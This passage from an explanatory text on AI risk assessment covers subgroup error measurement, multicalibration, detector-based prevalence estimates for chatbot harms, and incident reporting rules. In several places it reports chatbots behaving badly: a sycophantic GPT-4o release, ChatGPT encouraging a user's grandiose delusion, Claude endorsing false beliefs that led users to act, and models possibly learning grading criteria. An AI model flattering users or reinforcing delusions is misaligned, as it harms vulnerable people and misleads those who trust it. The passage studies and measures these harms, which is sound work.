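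Chance can also make cells appear to differ when their true failure rates are the same. If the true rate were 1% in all 120 cells, about 22 would show no failures and about three would show five or more, an observed rate of at least 3%. A developer who published only the cells with no failures would be reporting noise, as would a critic who published only the worst cells.

The best remedy is to recruit more people from the small groups instead of sampling at random. Statisticians can also use *partial pooling*, which pulls each group's estimate towards what its attributes would predict. This makes the estimates less noisy, but it works badly when a combination of attributes has a problem that the separate attributes don't predict. In the police test, simple addition based on the rates for white women and Black men would predict a false-match rate of about 0.5% for Black women, but the observed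 rate was 9.9%.

The National Physical Laboratory tested the replacement software for the police, made by the French company Idemia, on the same 401 volunteers. Its *Accuracy and Equitability Evaluation of Idemia Facial Recognition Algorithm* (2025) reports no errors of either kind, for any group, over a wide range of thresholds. But by the rule of three, finding no false matches among 60 Black women is still consistent with false matches for up to 5% of Black women. The laboratory also found the error-free range of thresholds using the same photographs on which it reported no errors, so the result needs to be confirmed on new faces.

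Outside that range, gaps returned. At a much stricter threshold, the software found 95.3% of Black men and 90.2% of Black women. The new algorithm is clearly better than the old one, a version from 2020, but the claim that it is free of bias depends on the setting. The Home Office's *Summary* (2025) of this second test says only that the settings will draw on the laboratory's evidence and that the service will be monitored in use.

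### Groups nobody thought of

All this assumes that someone has named the group. *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging* (2020), by Luke Oakden-Rayner and colleagues, describes what can happen when nobody has, using a model that looks for collapsed lungs on chest X-rays. The model scored 0.87 overall, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is guessing. Most of the patients with a collapsed lung already had a chest drain, the tube that doctors insert to treat it, and for them the score was 0.94. For patients without a drain, who had not yet been treated, it was 0.77. Breaking the results down by age and ethnicity would not have revealed this gap.

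*Slice discovery* is a family of methods for finding such groups, or slices, from the errors themselves. A typical method goes like this:

1. Run the system on cases with known answers and record where it fails.
2. Turn each case into an *embedding*, a list of numbers that places similar cases close together.
3. Group the cases by similarity and by error at once, so that the program looks for clusters of similar cases that fail unusually often.
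4. Have a person or a language model describe what the cases in a bad cluster share.
5. Collect new cases that fit the description and measure the failure rate on those.

The last step is needed because the method searches for the worst clusters, and some of them will be bad only by chance, like the three cells above.

The methods find some real weaknesses and miss many. Sabri Eyuboglu, Maya Varma and colleagues tested their method, *Domino* (2022), on 1,235 problems with a known weak slice and found the slice in 36% of them, 12 percentage points more than earlier methods. Clustering cannot separate groups of people if the embedding represents their data in the same way. For example, if an embedding places sentences in standard English and a dialect close together because they have the same meaning, a failure that affects only the dialect will be scattered across clusters.

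Newer methods rely more on language models. *LADDER* (2025), by Shantanu Ghosh and colleagues, uses one to propose reasons for an image classifier's failures, based on text associated with its successes and failures, and then tests those reasons. This avoids needing a fixed list of attributes. An assessor could do the same with a chatbot's conversations, but the clusters would often be topics, and someone would still have to work out which people raise them.

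### Checking every subgroup in a large family

Slice discovery gives no guarantee about the groups it does not report. Computer scientists have tried to get such a guarantee by choosing a large set of groups in advance, such as every combination of the recorded attributes, and checking them all.

Michael Kearns, Seth Neel, Aaron Roth and Zhiwei Steven Wu explain the need for this in *Preventing Fairness Gerrymandering* (2018). Imagine a fraud detector that wrongly flags 20% of young women and 20% of older men but no young men or older women. If the four groups are equally large, the rate is 10% for women, for men, for the young and for the old. Every single-attribute test passes. Their *subgroup audit* looks for any group g in the family that breaks this limit:

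P(x in g and y = 0) × | FP(g) − FP(all) | ≤ γ

Here y = 0 marks the people whom the system should not flag, FP is the share of them that it flags, and γ is the tolerance. The first factor is the group's size, counting only people who should not be flagged. This factor prevents a system from failing the audit because of a few unlucky cases, and it means that the amount of data needed grows only with the logarithm of the number of groups.

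This weighting by group size is a weakness when assessing residual risk. In the police search at a threshold of 0.80, if the people searched matched the proportions in the arrest figures, Black women would make up 1% of the searches and their false-match rate would be about 9 points above the average. The product is about 0.0009, so an auditor with a tolerance of 0.001 would pass the system. Anyone using this audit to protect a small group needs to choose γ based on that group's size, or report the gap without the weighting.

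Computation also limits the search. With 20 yes-or-no attributes, each of which a group can require, exclude or ignore, there are 3^20 groups, about 3.5 billion. Kearns and colleagues proved that finding the worst one is as hard as *weak agnostic learning*, a standard machine learning problem of finding a rule that predicts slightly better than chance in noisy data. No known method solves this problem efficiently in the worst case, even for fairly simple families of rules. In practice, auditors train a second model to predict where the first one errs. If it succeeds on fresh data, they have found a group for which the system fails, but if it doesn't, such a group may still exist.

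Multicalibration applies a similar idea to systems that give probabilities. A score is *calibrated* if, among cases scored at 10%, about 10% turn out positive. Úrsula Hébert-Johnson, Michael Kim, Omer Reingold and Guy Rothblum, in *Multicalibration* (2018), require this inside every group S in a chosen family and at every score v:

| E[ y − v | f(x) = v, x in S ] | ≤ α

Here f(x) is the system's score, y is 1 for a positive case and 0 otherwise, and α is the permitted error. The definition exempts cells too small to measure.

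A program can correct these errors by searching for a group and a score where the predicted probability doesn't match the actual rate, correcting the score for that group, and repeating. Suppose a chatbot company scores conversations for the probability that the user is in danger. Among conversations scored at 10%, the user is in danger in 10% overall, but in 25% of those with young teenagers who write in slang. The program raises the score for these teenagers' conversations to 25%, so more of them reach a human reviewer.

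The process must end, because each correction lowers the average squared error by the cell's share of the data times the square of the correction. If the slang writers at that score are 1% of conversations, the drop is 0.01 × 0.15² = 0.000225. The average squared error is always between 0 and 1, so at most about 4,400 corrections of that size are possible. That number is manageable, but finding the next cell to correct requires the same hard search that limits the subgroup audit.

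Meta uses a version of multicalibration in which developers supply the attributes but don't have to name the groups. Lorenzo Perini and colleagues at the company report in *MCGrad* (2025) that it runs in hundreds of production models. This is good evidence that the method works at scale, but the reported gains are in prediction quality, and showing that it reduces injuries among vulnerable users would need separate evidence. The extra step also may not always be worthwhile. Dutch Hansen and colleagues found in *When Is Multicalibration Post-Processing Necessary?* (2024) that models with good overall calibration were often close to multicalibrated already.

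Multicalibration also inherits any fault in the outcome. A check of the hospital algorithm's cost predictions by race would have raised little alarm.

### When nobody has recorded the group

Most companies don't know their users' ethnicity, health or sexual orientation, so they cannot run any of these tests on the people who matter most. They can ask users, and self-report gives the best labels for identity, but many people decline, often for good reason, and those who decline may differ from those who answer. Someone who fears that an employer will learn of a depression diagnosis, for example, is unlikely to disclose it. Self-report is also unreliable for conditions that people don't recognise in themselves, such as a developing delusion.

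A *proxy* is information used to infer which group a user belongs to. American lenders and regulators have long estimated ethnicity from surname and neighbourhood, and researchers who study chatbots have used first names. Proxies misclassify some individuals, which usually makes a gap between groups look smaller. Suppose 1,000 of 10,000 users belong to a group with a failure rate of 10%, while the rate for everyone else is 2%. A proxy correctly labels 700 of the members and wrongly labels 300 other users as members. If the proxy's errors are independent of the system's, the measured failure rates are 7.6% and 2.3%, a gap of about 5 percentage points instead of the true 8.

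The proxy's mistakes may well be related to the system's. If the 300 members whom the proxy overlooks are also the ones whom the system serves worst, with a failure rate of 20%, the measured gap shrinks to 2 points. Jiahao Chen, Nathan Kallus and colleagues showed in *Fairness Under Unawareness* (2019) that guessing ethnicity from surname and neighbourhood can instead exaggerate a difference, because where people live affects both the guess and the outcome.

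In an opt-in panel, paid or invited volunteers state their group and agree to take part in tests, so the assessor doesn't have to guess who belongs to which group. The police study recruited its adults from acting and extras agencies and its under-18s from the Police Cadets. Their labels are reliable, and they consented to the use of their photographs. But an actor in focus, facing a camera, is a much easier subject than a stranger in a car park at night, and panel members who know they are testing a chatbot will probably not confide in it as a distressed user would. A panel may be more useful for checking a proxy. If the assessor can use the volunteers to measure how often the proxy mislabels each group, and whether it does so more often when the system fails, they can correct the estimate for all users.

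Privacy law has been a further obstacle in Europe. The EU's data protection rules generally forbid the processing of sensitive data, such as ethnicity, health and sexual orientation, without a specific exemption. Age and sex do not count as sensitive data. The AI Act originally let providers of high-risk systems process sensitive data, where strictly necessary, to detect and correct bias. The 2026 amendment extends this permission to deployers and to other AI systems. Organisations that use it must show that other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not be adequate. They must also restrict access to the data and delete it once they have corrected the bias. The permission does not require organisations to look for bias in any particular group, and it does not give them labels that users prefer to keep private.

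## Measuring rare harm in live use

Testing a system on prepared cases shows how it handles them, but not how often they arise among real users. *Production measurement*, an estimate made from real use of the released system, can show this, but the worst harms are rare and nobody labels them as they happen. A chatbot company has to search millions of conversations for the few that went badly, then work out how many it missed.

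### From conversations to a rate

A sound measurement goes roughly like this:

1. Clinicians or other experts define the harm in writing, with examples of what counts and what doesn't.
2. The company draws a random sample of conversations.
3. A detector, usually a language model that has the definition in its instructions, flags the ones that seem to fit.
4. People read some of the flagged conversations and some of the unflagged ones, without knowing which are which.
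5. The company uses their labels to correct the detector's count.
6. It reports the corrected rate with an interval, for each group if it can.

Nobody counts a hazard that hasn't been defined, even if staff are worried about it. OpenAI released the sycophantic GPT-4o update based on its metrics, although the team in charge of ChatGPT's tone had already set up an internal channel to discuss the problem, according to Khaleej Times' *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*.

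The measured frequency of harm also depends on the unit counted. In *Practical tips for reducing chatbot psychosis* (2025), Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, analysed more than a million words of transcripts of Allan Brooks's conversations with ChatGPT. For nearly a month, ChatGPT encouraged Brooks's belief that the world's fate was in his hands. A count of messages would include Brooks a great many times, a count of weekly users about four times, and a count of users over a year only once.

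### Correcting the count

Suppose that in 0.15% of conversations the user is in danger, and that the detector has a recall of 80% and a specificity of 99.9%. It correctly flags 0.12% of all conversations and wrongly flags about 0.10%. The flagged share is therefore 0.22%, and only about 55% of the flags are right. If the company knows the detector's error rates, it can recover the true figure:

true prevalence = (flagged share + specificity − 1) / (recall + specificity − 1)

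The top line removes the false alarms, and the bottom line allows for the missed cases. Here it gives 0.0012 / 0.799, or 0.15%.

The estimate depends heavily on specificity. If the company wrongly assumed 99.95%, its estimate would rise to 0.21%. If it assumed 99.8%, the estimate would fall to 0.02%. A detector with a specificity of 99.78% would flag 0.22% of conversations even if no user were in danger. The estimate is less sensitive to errors in recall. Assuming 90% instead of 80% would lower it to 0.13%.

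To measure specificity to within 0.01 percentage points, people would have to label about 380,000 harmless conversations. Estimating the rate of harm from flagged conversations takes much less labeling. Reviewers read a sample of them to estimate precision, multiply the share of all conversations that were flagged by that precision, and divide by recall. Reading 1,000 flagged conversations would give the precision to within about three percentage points.

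Recall is harder to estimate, because the missed cases are scattered among the unflagged conversations. A random sample of 10,000 of these conversations would contain about three missed cases. Finding three is compatible with a recall from 58% to 95%, and a true prevalence from 0.13% to 0.21%. The company can get a better estimate by reading more of the conversations that the detector almost flagged, and weighting the results to correct for the oversampling. But this helps little with users whose way of writing the detector doesn't recognise, since their conversations get low scores.

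The users whose harm a detector misses may well belong to one group. Suppose the true prevalence in a group is 0.30%, twice the overall figure, but the detector's recall there is only 50%. If a company corrected the group's count using the overall recall of 80%, it would report 0.19% and miss most of the group's extra risk. Each group therefore needs its own check of unflagged conversations.

Rates per user are even harder to measure, because every message is another chance for a false alarm. If a detector wrongly flags one harmless message in 10,000, and each user sends 100 messages a week, about 1% of harmless users will be wrongly flagged at least once each week, more than six times the 0.15% in the example.

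### OpenAI's October 2025 figures

The best-known production figures come from OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025), which accompanied an update to ChatGPT's default model. OpenAI wrote detailed guides to three kinds of sensitive conversation, estimated how common each was, and compared the new model with older ones. More than 170 clinicians helped by writing ideal answers, rating responses or advising.

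| | Possible psychosis or mania | Suicide and self-harm | Emotional reliance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of weekly users | 0.07% | 0.15% | 0.15% |
| Share of messages | 0.01% | 0.05% | 0.03% |
| Fewer undesired responses in live use | 65% | 65% | about 80% |
| Fewer in automated tests on hard cases | 89% | 61% | 94% |
| Fewer according to clinicians, on hard cases | 39% | 52% | 42% |

The figures for live use and automated tests compare the October model with the August one, while the clinicians compared the October model with the older GPT-4o. The automated figures follow from OpenAI's compliance scores. For psychosis and mania, for example, compliance rose from 27% to 92%, so non-compliance fell from 73% to 8%.

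Raicu notes in *About Chatbot Psychosis* that OpenAI's chief executive had recently put ChatGPT's weekly users at 800 million. Based on that figure, about 560,000 people a week showed possible signs of psychosis or mania, and 1.2 million had conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. Adding the categories together would count some users more than once. The suicide figures also use two definitions, because the share of messages includes implicit signs and the share of users does not.

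These figures are best read as order-of-magnitude estimates. OpenAI calls them an initial analysis and warns that they may "change materially" as its methods and users change. It says it tolerates false alarms to get useful recall, but it doesn't report recall, specificity or an uncertainty interval, or say whether it corrected the raw counts. An error of 0.05 percentage points in specificity would move an estimate by about 0.06 points, nearly as much as the 0.07% estimate itself.

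The 2025 shares are also getting old. In February, OpenAI's *An update on our mental health-related work* (2026) raised the user count to over 900 million but gave no new shares. By September the count had passed one billion, according to OpenAI's *Introducing MentalHealthBench* (2026), which presents a new offline evaluation. Multiplying the 2025 shares by a billion would assume that neither the users nor the model had changed.

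Raicu quotes Adler's warning that AI companies tend to publish analyses that reflect well on them. OpenAI did put the 65–80% improvement in the subtitle of its post. But a figure implying that 1.2 million people a week may be planning suicide is not good publicity, and outsiders would know much less without it.

### Distress, poor answers and harm

Those 1.2 million people were in distress, but ChatGPT didn't necessarily harm them. Many would have felt the same without it, and some probably got a good answer. Residual risk depends on how many got an inadequate answer and how many of those were harmed as a result.

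OpenAI published an estimate of how many users show signs of distress, but only a relative reduction for inadequate answers and no figure for harm. A 65% reduction could mean that inadequate answers fell from 10% to 3.5%, or from 1% to 0.35%. If each of the 1.2 million users had one relevant exchange a week, 42,000 answers a week would still be inadequate at the higher rate and 4,200 at the lower. Someone deciding whether the remaining risk is acceptable needs to know the actual rate.

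OpenAI counts a response as "undesired" if it doesn't fully comply with the company's own guides, which it also used to teach the model. Some of the improvement may therefore show only that the model learned the grading criteria. The clinicians saw smaller gains, but they were comparing against a different model, so the gap doesn't prove this.

Clinicians don't always agree on what counts as a bad answer. Pairs of OpenAI's experts reached the same verdict on 71–77% of responses. If all the disagreement were random error, each expert would be wrong about 15% of the time. If only 2% of live answers were inadequate, an expert with that error rate would mark about 16% as inadequate, and nearly all of those verdicts would be wrong. Ordinary conversations are probably easier to judge than the difficult ones OpenAI used, and some disagreement reflects real differences in clinical opinion. Even so,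 a company can't measure a rare failure with one label of this quality per conversation. It needs several reviewers for each conversation, or a narrower question for them to answer.

Measuring harm also requires a comparison with what would have happened otherwise. Even a perfect count of suicidal users who got bad answers wouldn't show how many would have been safer with a better answer or with no chatbot.

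### Live comparisons between models

A company can avoid some of these problems by measuring only the difference in harm between two models. In an *A/B test*, it randomly assigns users to an old or a new model and applies the same detector to both. If the detector's errors are the same for both models, the comparison can be fair even when the absolute rates are wrong.

OpenAI's *GPT-5.1 Instant and GPT-5.1 Thinking System Card Addendum* (2025) reports such tests alongside the offline ones. Each comparison is with the model that GPT-5.1 replaced:

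| Model and subject | Offline evaluation | Live test | Confidence in live result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instant, delusion, psychosis or mania | Slightly worse (0.944 to 0.883) | Slightly better | Low |
| Thinking, delusion, psychosis or mania | Better (0.466 to 0.684) | Slightly better | Low |
| Instant, emotional reliance | Slightly worse (0.986 to 0.945) | Worse | Low |
| Thinking, emotional reliance | Slightly worse (0.812 to 0.785) | Better | High |
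| Instant, suicide and self-harm | Slightly better on both tests | No change | Low |
| Thinking, suicide and self-harm | Level on one test, worse on the other | Better | Low |

Only one of the six live results had high statistical confidence, and in that one the offline evaluation showed a change in the opposite direction. OpenAI says the error bars are wide because bad responses are so rare and A/B tests are relatively small. It doesn't give the rates or the error bars.

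The offline and live results could both be right. OpenAI's offline cases are mostly very long conversations in which an earlier model has already misbehaved, so a new model could improve in everyday exchanges and get worse in these. A user deep in a delusion is having a long, difficult conversation, so the offline score may be the better guide for that user.

A company would need about 2,300 relevant conversations per model to have an 80% chance of detecting in a live test that a new model had halved inadequate answers from 2% to 1%. If one conversation in a thousand is relevant, it would need 2.3 million conversations per model, or about 115 million to detect the same change for a group that makes up 2% of users. The company can therefore have a result for all users years before it has one for a small group.

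OpenAI has not resolved the conflict between its offline and live results on self-harm. When it released GPT-5.3 Instant in March 2026, it reported no increase in undesirable self-harm responses in live testing and promised to investigate why the offline results differed. It reported and promised the same five months later with GPT-5.6.

### An audit of 20,000 conversations

Slingshot AI, a smaller company that makes a mental health support chatbot called Ash, has published more detail. In *Beyond Simulations*, Stamatis, Meyerhoff and colleagues (2026) checked how often Ash failed to offer crisis resources, such as a helpline, to users who disclosed suicidal thoughts or self-injury. Four of the six authors work for Slingshot.

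The chatbot Ash has two safeguards. It is trained to recognise risk and suggest help, and a separate classifier checks users' messages and displays a banner with crisis resources. The team sampled 10,000 conversations from September 2025 and 10,000 from December. A language model assessed each conversation four times. When it flagged a conversation that the classifier had missed, two psychologists reviewed the conversation, and a third settled disagreements.

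| | September | December |
|---|---|---|
| Judge runs needed for a flag | 1 of 4 | 3 of 4 |
| Conversations flagged | 576 | 224 |
| Already caught by the classifier | 300 | 156 |
| Sent to psychologists | 276 | 68 |
| Confirmed risk | 45 | 35 |
| No crisis resources offered | 3 | 0 |

The team raised the threshold between the two batches because the psychologists couldn't keep up with the false alarms. Raising the threshold can hide failures, since fewer conversations reach a human reader. This change probably hid few, because at least three of the four runs had flagged all three of September's failures, and none turned up among the 318 conversations with only one or two flags. But the fall from three failures to none does not show improvement, because even if the failure rate had stayed the same, all three would occur in September one time in eight.

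All three failures concerned self-injury without suicidal intent. In one, the user wrote an ambiguous abbreviation at the end of the conversation. In another, Ash got the user to commit to contacting another person but gave no helpline. In the last, Ash calmed the user without mentioning crisis resources, and the user later wrote that the urge had gone. Stamatis and colleagues rightly count all three as failures under their protocol, but Ash may have helped the last user. A reply can also pass because it contains a helpline number, even if it is otherwise cold or useless.

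The paper's headline failure rate is 0.38%, or three of the 800 flagged conversations, but the psychologists found no risk in 264 of those 800. The methods section defines the main measure as a share of *confirmed* cases, which would be three of 80, or 3.8%, with an interval extending to about 11%. Those 80 are the harder cases, because the classifier missed all of them. If the 456 conversations it caught were also genuine cases, the rate among all detected cases would be about 0.6%.

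Psychologists also read 600 random conversations, without seeing the automated verdicts, to look for cases the judge had missed. Six contained real risk, and Ash had offered help in all of them. The judge had flagged those six and five harmless conversations. Since there were no failures in the 600 conversations, the team used the rule of three to put an upper bound of 0.50% on the failure rate. But that rate is a share of all conversations, and 99% of those sampled contained no risk. For users at risk, the relevant sample is the six risky conversations, and zero failures in six is compatible with a failure rate as high as 39%.

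The prevalence estimate also remains uncertain after correction. At the stricter threshold, the judge flagged 482 of the 20,000 conversations, or 2.4%. With the measured recall of 100% and specificity of 99.2%, the correction formula gives a true prevalence of about 1.6%. The interval for specificity runs from 98.1% to 99.7%, and across that range alone the estimate varies from 0.5% to 2.1%.

Running the judge four times adds less protection than it might seem to, because a model that misinterprets the task will usually repeat its mistake. Only comparison with human labels can expose such an error. *From Clinical Judgment to Checkable Rules* (2026) describes a judge based on Llama 3.3 that gave identical verdicts in three runs, yet called for a crisis resource in 55 of 65 replies that already contained one. When asked only whether a resource was present, the same model identified one in 54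 of those 55.

The psychologists in the Ash audit agreed on 97% of the conversations they both read, far more than OpenAI's experts did. Their task was easier, because they judged whether a user disclosed self-harm and whether a helpline appeared, which are closer to matters of fact than whether a reply was good.

The audit covers only users who had agreed to share their data for research. Stamatis and colleagues acknowledge that these users may differ from others in distress, trust or engagement. Someone who hides self-harm from family may be especially unwilling to share a transcript. The transcripts are private, so outsiders can't repeat the labelling. The results also apply only to suicide and self-injury, and the team doesn't claim that the method would work for delusions, mania or eating disorders without further validation.

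Live conversations contained things that a test writer would be unlikely to invent. One user had made up a private code of shapes and colours for self-harm and levels of risk. The classifier missed the messages in this code, but the chatbot interpreted them correctly and offered crisis resources.

### Disempowerment in conversations with Claude

In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) tried to measure situational disempowerment among users of Anthropic's chatbot Claude. This is a vaguer concept than suicide risk, which has an established clinical definition. The paper calls people *situationally disempowered* to the extent that their beliefs about reality are inaccurate, their value judgments are not authentically their own, or their actions conflict with their values. Two of the paper's four authors are from Anthropic.

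It is seldom possible to tell a person's real values from a transcript, so the study mainly measures the *potential* for disempowerment. Reality distortion potential is severe when, for example, Claude confirms a delusion or gives fabricated information. Value judgment distortion potential arises when a user leaves moral judgments to Claude. Action distortion potential arises when Claude takes over the user's decisions or writes personal messages for the user to send.

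The team analysed 1.5 million consumer conversations from 12 to 19 December 2025. A small model removed those with little relevance, such as purely technical work. A larger model rated the rest from none to severe on each measure and checked for signs that potential harm had become actual, such as regret or action based on a false belief.

Severe reality distortion potential appeared in 0.076% of conversations, about one in 1,300. The other two kinds were rarer at the severe level, but each still appeared in more than one in 10,000 conversations. Actual reality distortion appeared in 0.048% (95% interval 0.045–0.052%) and actual action distortion in 0.018% (0.016–0.021%). Some users ended relationships or confronted supposed conspirators because of beliefs Claude had endorsed. Others sent messages Claude had drafted and immediately regretted it.

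Risk varied widely by subject. About 8% of conversations on relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential for some kind of harm, compared with about 5% on health and under 1% on software development. Software accounted for about 40% of all conversations, which pulls the overall rate down.

Sharma and colleagues also rated four *amplifying factors*:

- Vulnerability, such as an acute crisis or isolation, was severe in about one conversation in 300.
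- Attachment means a strong emotional bond with the chatbot.
- Reliance and dependency means needing the chatbot to get through daily life.
- Authority projection means treating the chatbot as a superior whose guidance settles matters.

Both potential and actual disempowerment mostly became more common as each factor became more severe. Authority projection and attachment had the strongest links with actual disempowerment. Groups at risk might therefore be found from signs in their conversations, without asking anyone for a diagnosis. But the links don't prove that vulnerability causes the harm, because the same model rated both from the same transcript, and a desperate tone could have raised both ratings.

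The narrow intervals make the estimates look more precise than they are, because they cover only sampling error. The first screening step kept almost 90% of the relevant conversations. Correcting for the conversations it missed would raise the rate of actual reality distortion from 0.048% to about 0.053%, which is outside the published interval. The main classifier was within one severity level of human raters more than 95% of the time, but this is a loose test on a four-level scale, since a one-level error can turn a moderate case into a severe one.

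The team believes its rates of actual disempowerment are probably too low. Many people never return to the chat to say that they regret something, and most of those who acted on a false belief still held it. That is a good argument, but false alarms raise the measured rates. If 0.076% of conversations are flagged, a specificity of 99.95% would make about two thirds of the flags wrong. Such errors appear in the study, where a common type of conversation flagged for authority projection was users ordering Claude to act as *their* servant.

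Users who sent feedback gave a thumbs-up more often than average to conversations flagged for each of the three kinds of disempowerment potential. User approval would therefore be a poor measure of this harm, as it was with the sycophantic GPT-4o. In the same feedback data, moderate and severe cases became more common between late 2024 and late 2025, but the people who send feedback may have changed over that time, and the team doesn't attribute the rise to any particular model.

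Comparing these rates with OpenAI's would not show which chatbot is safer, because OpenAI counted users and messages, Anthropic counted conversations, and the two companies set different thresholds for distress.

### Who reads the conversations

Checking a detector requires someone to read what users wrote, often in severe distress. Sharma and colleagues limited this by using Clio, a tool in which models read the conversations and researchers see only summaries of groups of similar ones. Nobody looked at a user's data without permission. However, this means the researchers can't open a surprising conversation to check whether the model misread it.

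*Inside 'Project Lily'* (Cox, 2026) reports that OpenAI is hiring hundreds of contractors to read real ChatGPT conversations and rate the replies, partly to make the chatbot less sycophantic. The contractors don't see usernames, and OpenAI tries to remove personal information first, but it admits that sensitive details can get through. One person who works with the conversations doubted that users know people are reading them. Anthropic told Cox that it also uses human review to improve its models.

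Reading teenagers' chatbot conversations has a safety purpose, but it may also distort measurements of distress. If teenagers learn that strangers or parents might see what they write, some will stop confiding in the chatbot. The measured prevalence of distress would then fall even though those teenagers were still distressed.

Measuring harm takes far fewer reviewers than intervening does. At five minutes per conversation, reading the 1,000 flagged and 10,000 unflagged conversations in the earlier example would take about 920 hours, or twice that if two people read each one. If the detector instead flagged 0.22% of 800 million weekly users and the company wanted a person to look at every case, it would need about 3,700 full-time reviewers. They would read the private messages of 1.76 million people a week, nearly half of them flagged by mistake.

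In practice, review teams seem to be much smaller. Pulitzer Center's *Inside the OpenAI Team Reading the Darkest Chats Too Late To Help* describes a tiny group that can't keep up with millions of messages. An assessor who counts human review as a safeguard should ask what share of flagged cases a person sees, and how soon.

Reviewers' next steps vary. In 2025, OpenAI said that it might refer imminent threats to other people to the police, but that it was not referring self-harm cases, out of respect for privacy. For teenagers with linked accounts, it described a system in which trained reviewers help decide whether to notify a parent, and share only what the parent or emergency services need to protect the teenager. Each policy gives up some privacy for some protection, and a measurement of live use that counts only the chatbot's replies would miss the effects of both policies.

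### Outcomes outside the chat

The most serious outcomes happen where the company can't see them. A user who stops writing may have recovered, switched to another chatbot or died, and the transcript would look the same in each case. *Seeking Late Night Life Lines* (2025), a study of people who turned to chatbots in a mental health crisis, describes the overall prevalence and causes of harm as unclear.

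Systems that make decisions have a version of this problem. A bank learns whether the people it lent to repaid, but not whether the people it refused would have. If it wrongly refuses one group more often, its repayment records won't show this. The bank could find out by approving a small random share of the applicants it would normally refuse, at some cost in bad loans.

Companies that run chatbots can survey their users directly. In 2024, OpenAI safety researchers and an MIT team analysed survey responses from more than 4,000 ChatGPT users about their emotional well-being, according to a news report on the MIT Media Lab's website. Surveys can reveal loneliness or dependence that never appears in a transcript. Surveys of this size are too small to detect the rarest harms, because a harm that appeared in none of 4,000 responses could still affect about one in 1,300 users. People in the worst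 state are also among the least likely to reply.

A stronger design would survey both groups in an A/B test some weeks later, so that random assignment separates the model's effect from distress users already had. This works for common outcomes such as sleep or loneliness. For suicide, no test of a realistic size would be large enough to detect a difference, and a company that suspected one version was more dangerous could not ethically keep people on it to find out.

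Hospitals and coroners record injuries and deaths but rarely know what the person discussed with a chatbot. The company that runs the chatbot has the conversation but doesn't know what happened to the person afterwards. With consent, researchers could link the two sets of records for a panel of volunteers. Until someone does this, neither the company nor the hospitals and coroners can calculate how often a bad answer leads to serious harm.

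## Incident reports, complaints and lawsuits as evidence

A company cannot see what happens to users after they close the chat, but it may hear later from them or from their relatives, doctors and lawyers. These reports can describe what happened next and reveal harms that nobody thought to measure. They come only from people who noticed a harm and reported it, so they are much better at showing that a harm exists than how common it is.

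### How cases get lost

Before anyone files a report, complaint or lawsuit, someone has to recognise the harm and suspect that an AI system contributed to it. A person with a developing delusion may believe that the chatbot is helping, and an applicant whom a hiring program rejects unfairly sees only an ordinary rejection. Adam Raine, a 16-year-old from California, died by suicide in April 2025, and his parents found his conversations with ChatGPT when they searched his phone after his death. If they had been unable to open the phone, they might never have connected his death with a chatbot.

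The family then needs somewhere to report the case. A thumbs-down button records that a user disliked an answer, which is little use to a parent whose child wrote the messages. The parent can complain to a regulator, which takes time, or sue, which requires a lawyer. Even a lawsuit may end before the evidence becomes public. In January 2026, Character.AI, whose chatbots play fictional characters, and Google agreed to settle suits by several families without disclosing the terms.

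Children and people in psychosis are among the least likely to report harm. Children usually depend on an adult to notice and act. Others struggle with the language of the complaint form, or fear that a complaint would expose a diagnosis or their immigration status. A wrongful-death suit needs a surviving relative or an executor to bring it, so if someone dies without close family, there may be nobody to file one.

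Small differences at each step add up. In this invented example, an AI system harms equal numbers of adults and teenagers, and each percentage is a share of the cases that survived the step before:

| | Adults | Teenagers |
|---|---|---|
| People harmed | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Someone recognises the harm | 60% | 40% |
| Someone suspects the AI system | 50% | 30% |
| Someone reports it | 40% | 20% |
| The case becomes public | 50% | 50% |
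| Public cases | 60 | 12 |

Anyone who counted public cases would conclude that the system was five times as dangerous to adults.

### Duties to report

EU lawmakers have made part of this route compulsory. The AI Act defines a *serious incident* as an incident or malfunction that directly or indirectly leads to one of four outcomes:

- a death or serious harm to a person's health
- serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
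- a breach of EU obligations that protect fundamental rights
- serious harm to property or the environment.

The textbook chapter *Operation and Monitoring of an AI System* explains that a deployer of a high-risk system must report an incident to the provider, which must then inform the authorities and fix the system. Under Article 73 of the EU AI Act, the provider must report once it establishes that the system caused the incident or is reasonably likely to have caused it, and no later than 15 days after learning of the incident. The limit is 10 days for a death, and two days for a disruption of critical infrastructure or a widespread infringement. The provider may send an incomplete report first and finish it later.

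The reporting duty in Article 73 covers only high-risk systems, such as programs that help decide who gets a job or a loan. The 2026 amendment postponed the main rules for these systems to 2 December 2027, and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into products already covered by EU safety rules. The duty will therefore have little practical effect before those dates. A general-purpose chatbot is not usually high-risk, but Article 55 has required developers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents to the European Commission's AI Office since August 2025.

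These reporting duties depend on the company's own view of what caused the harm. OpenAI denies that ChatGPT caused Adam Raine's death, and a company that took the same view of a death in Europe might decide it had nothing to report. Under Article 73, a suspected link is enough to require a report of a death, but the company still judges whether to suspect one. Discrimination is even harder to report as an incident because it often becomes visible only when someone compares hundreds of decisions.

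Medical devices have had such rules for decades, and EU device law sets the same limits of 15, 10 and two days. In the United States, manufacturers generally have 30 days to report that a device may have caused or contributed to a death or serious injury. They must also report a malfunction that hurt nobody if a recurrence would be likely to cause death or serious injury. The AI Act's definition leaves out such near misses. Hospitals must also report device-related deaths, so the system does not rely on the patient or the manufacturer to notice them, whereas a teenager using a chatbot alone has no equivalent institution to report harm.

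Even mature reporting systems miss most cases. Lorna Hazell and Saad Shakir reviewed 37 studies of drug side effects in *Under-Reporting of Adverse Drug Reactions* (2006) and found that, in the median study, 94% of reactions went unreported. Doctors at least know which drug they prescribed, but few AI users could say which version of a model answered them on a given day. Some versions are also short-lived. OpenAI's sycophantic version of GPT-4o, for example, was in general use for only a few days.

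### Public databases

Researchers also collect incidents from published accounts. Editors of the AI Incident Database, a public archive, group texts about the same event into one entry, while the OECD's AI Incidents Monitor finds events automatically in the news. The archive's entry on Adam Raine's death includes *Our approach to mental health-related litigation* (2025), a statement by the defendant, OpenAI. Such entries record what people have said about an event, but the editors can seldom check who is right.

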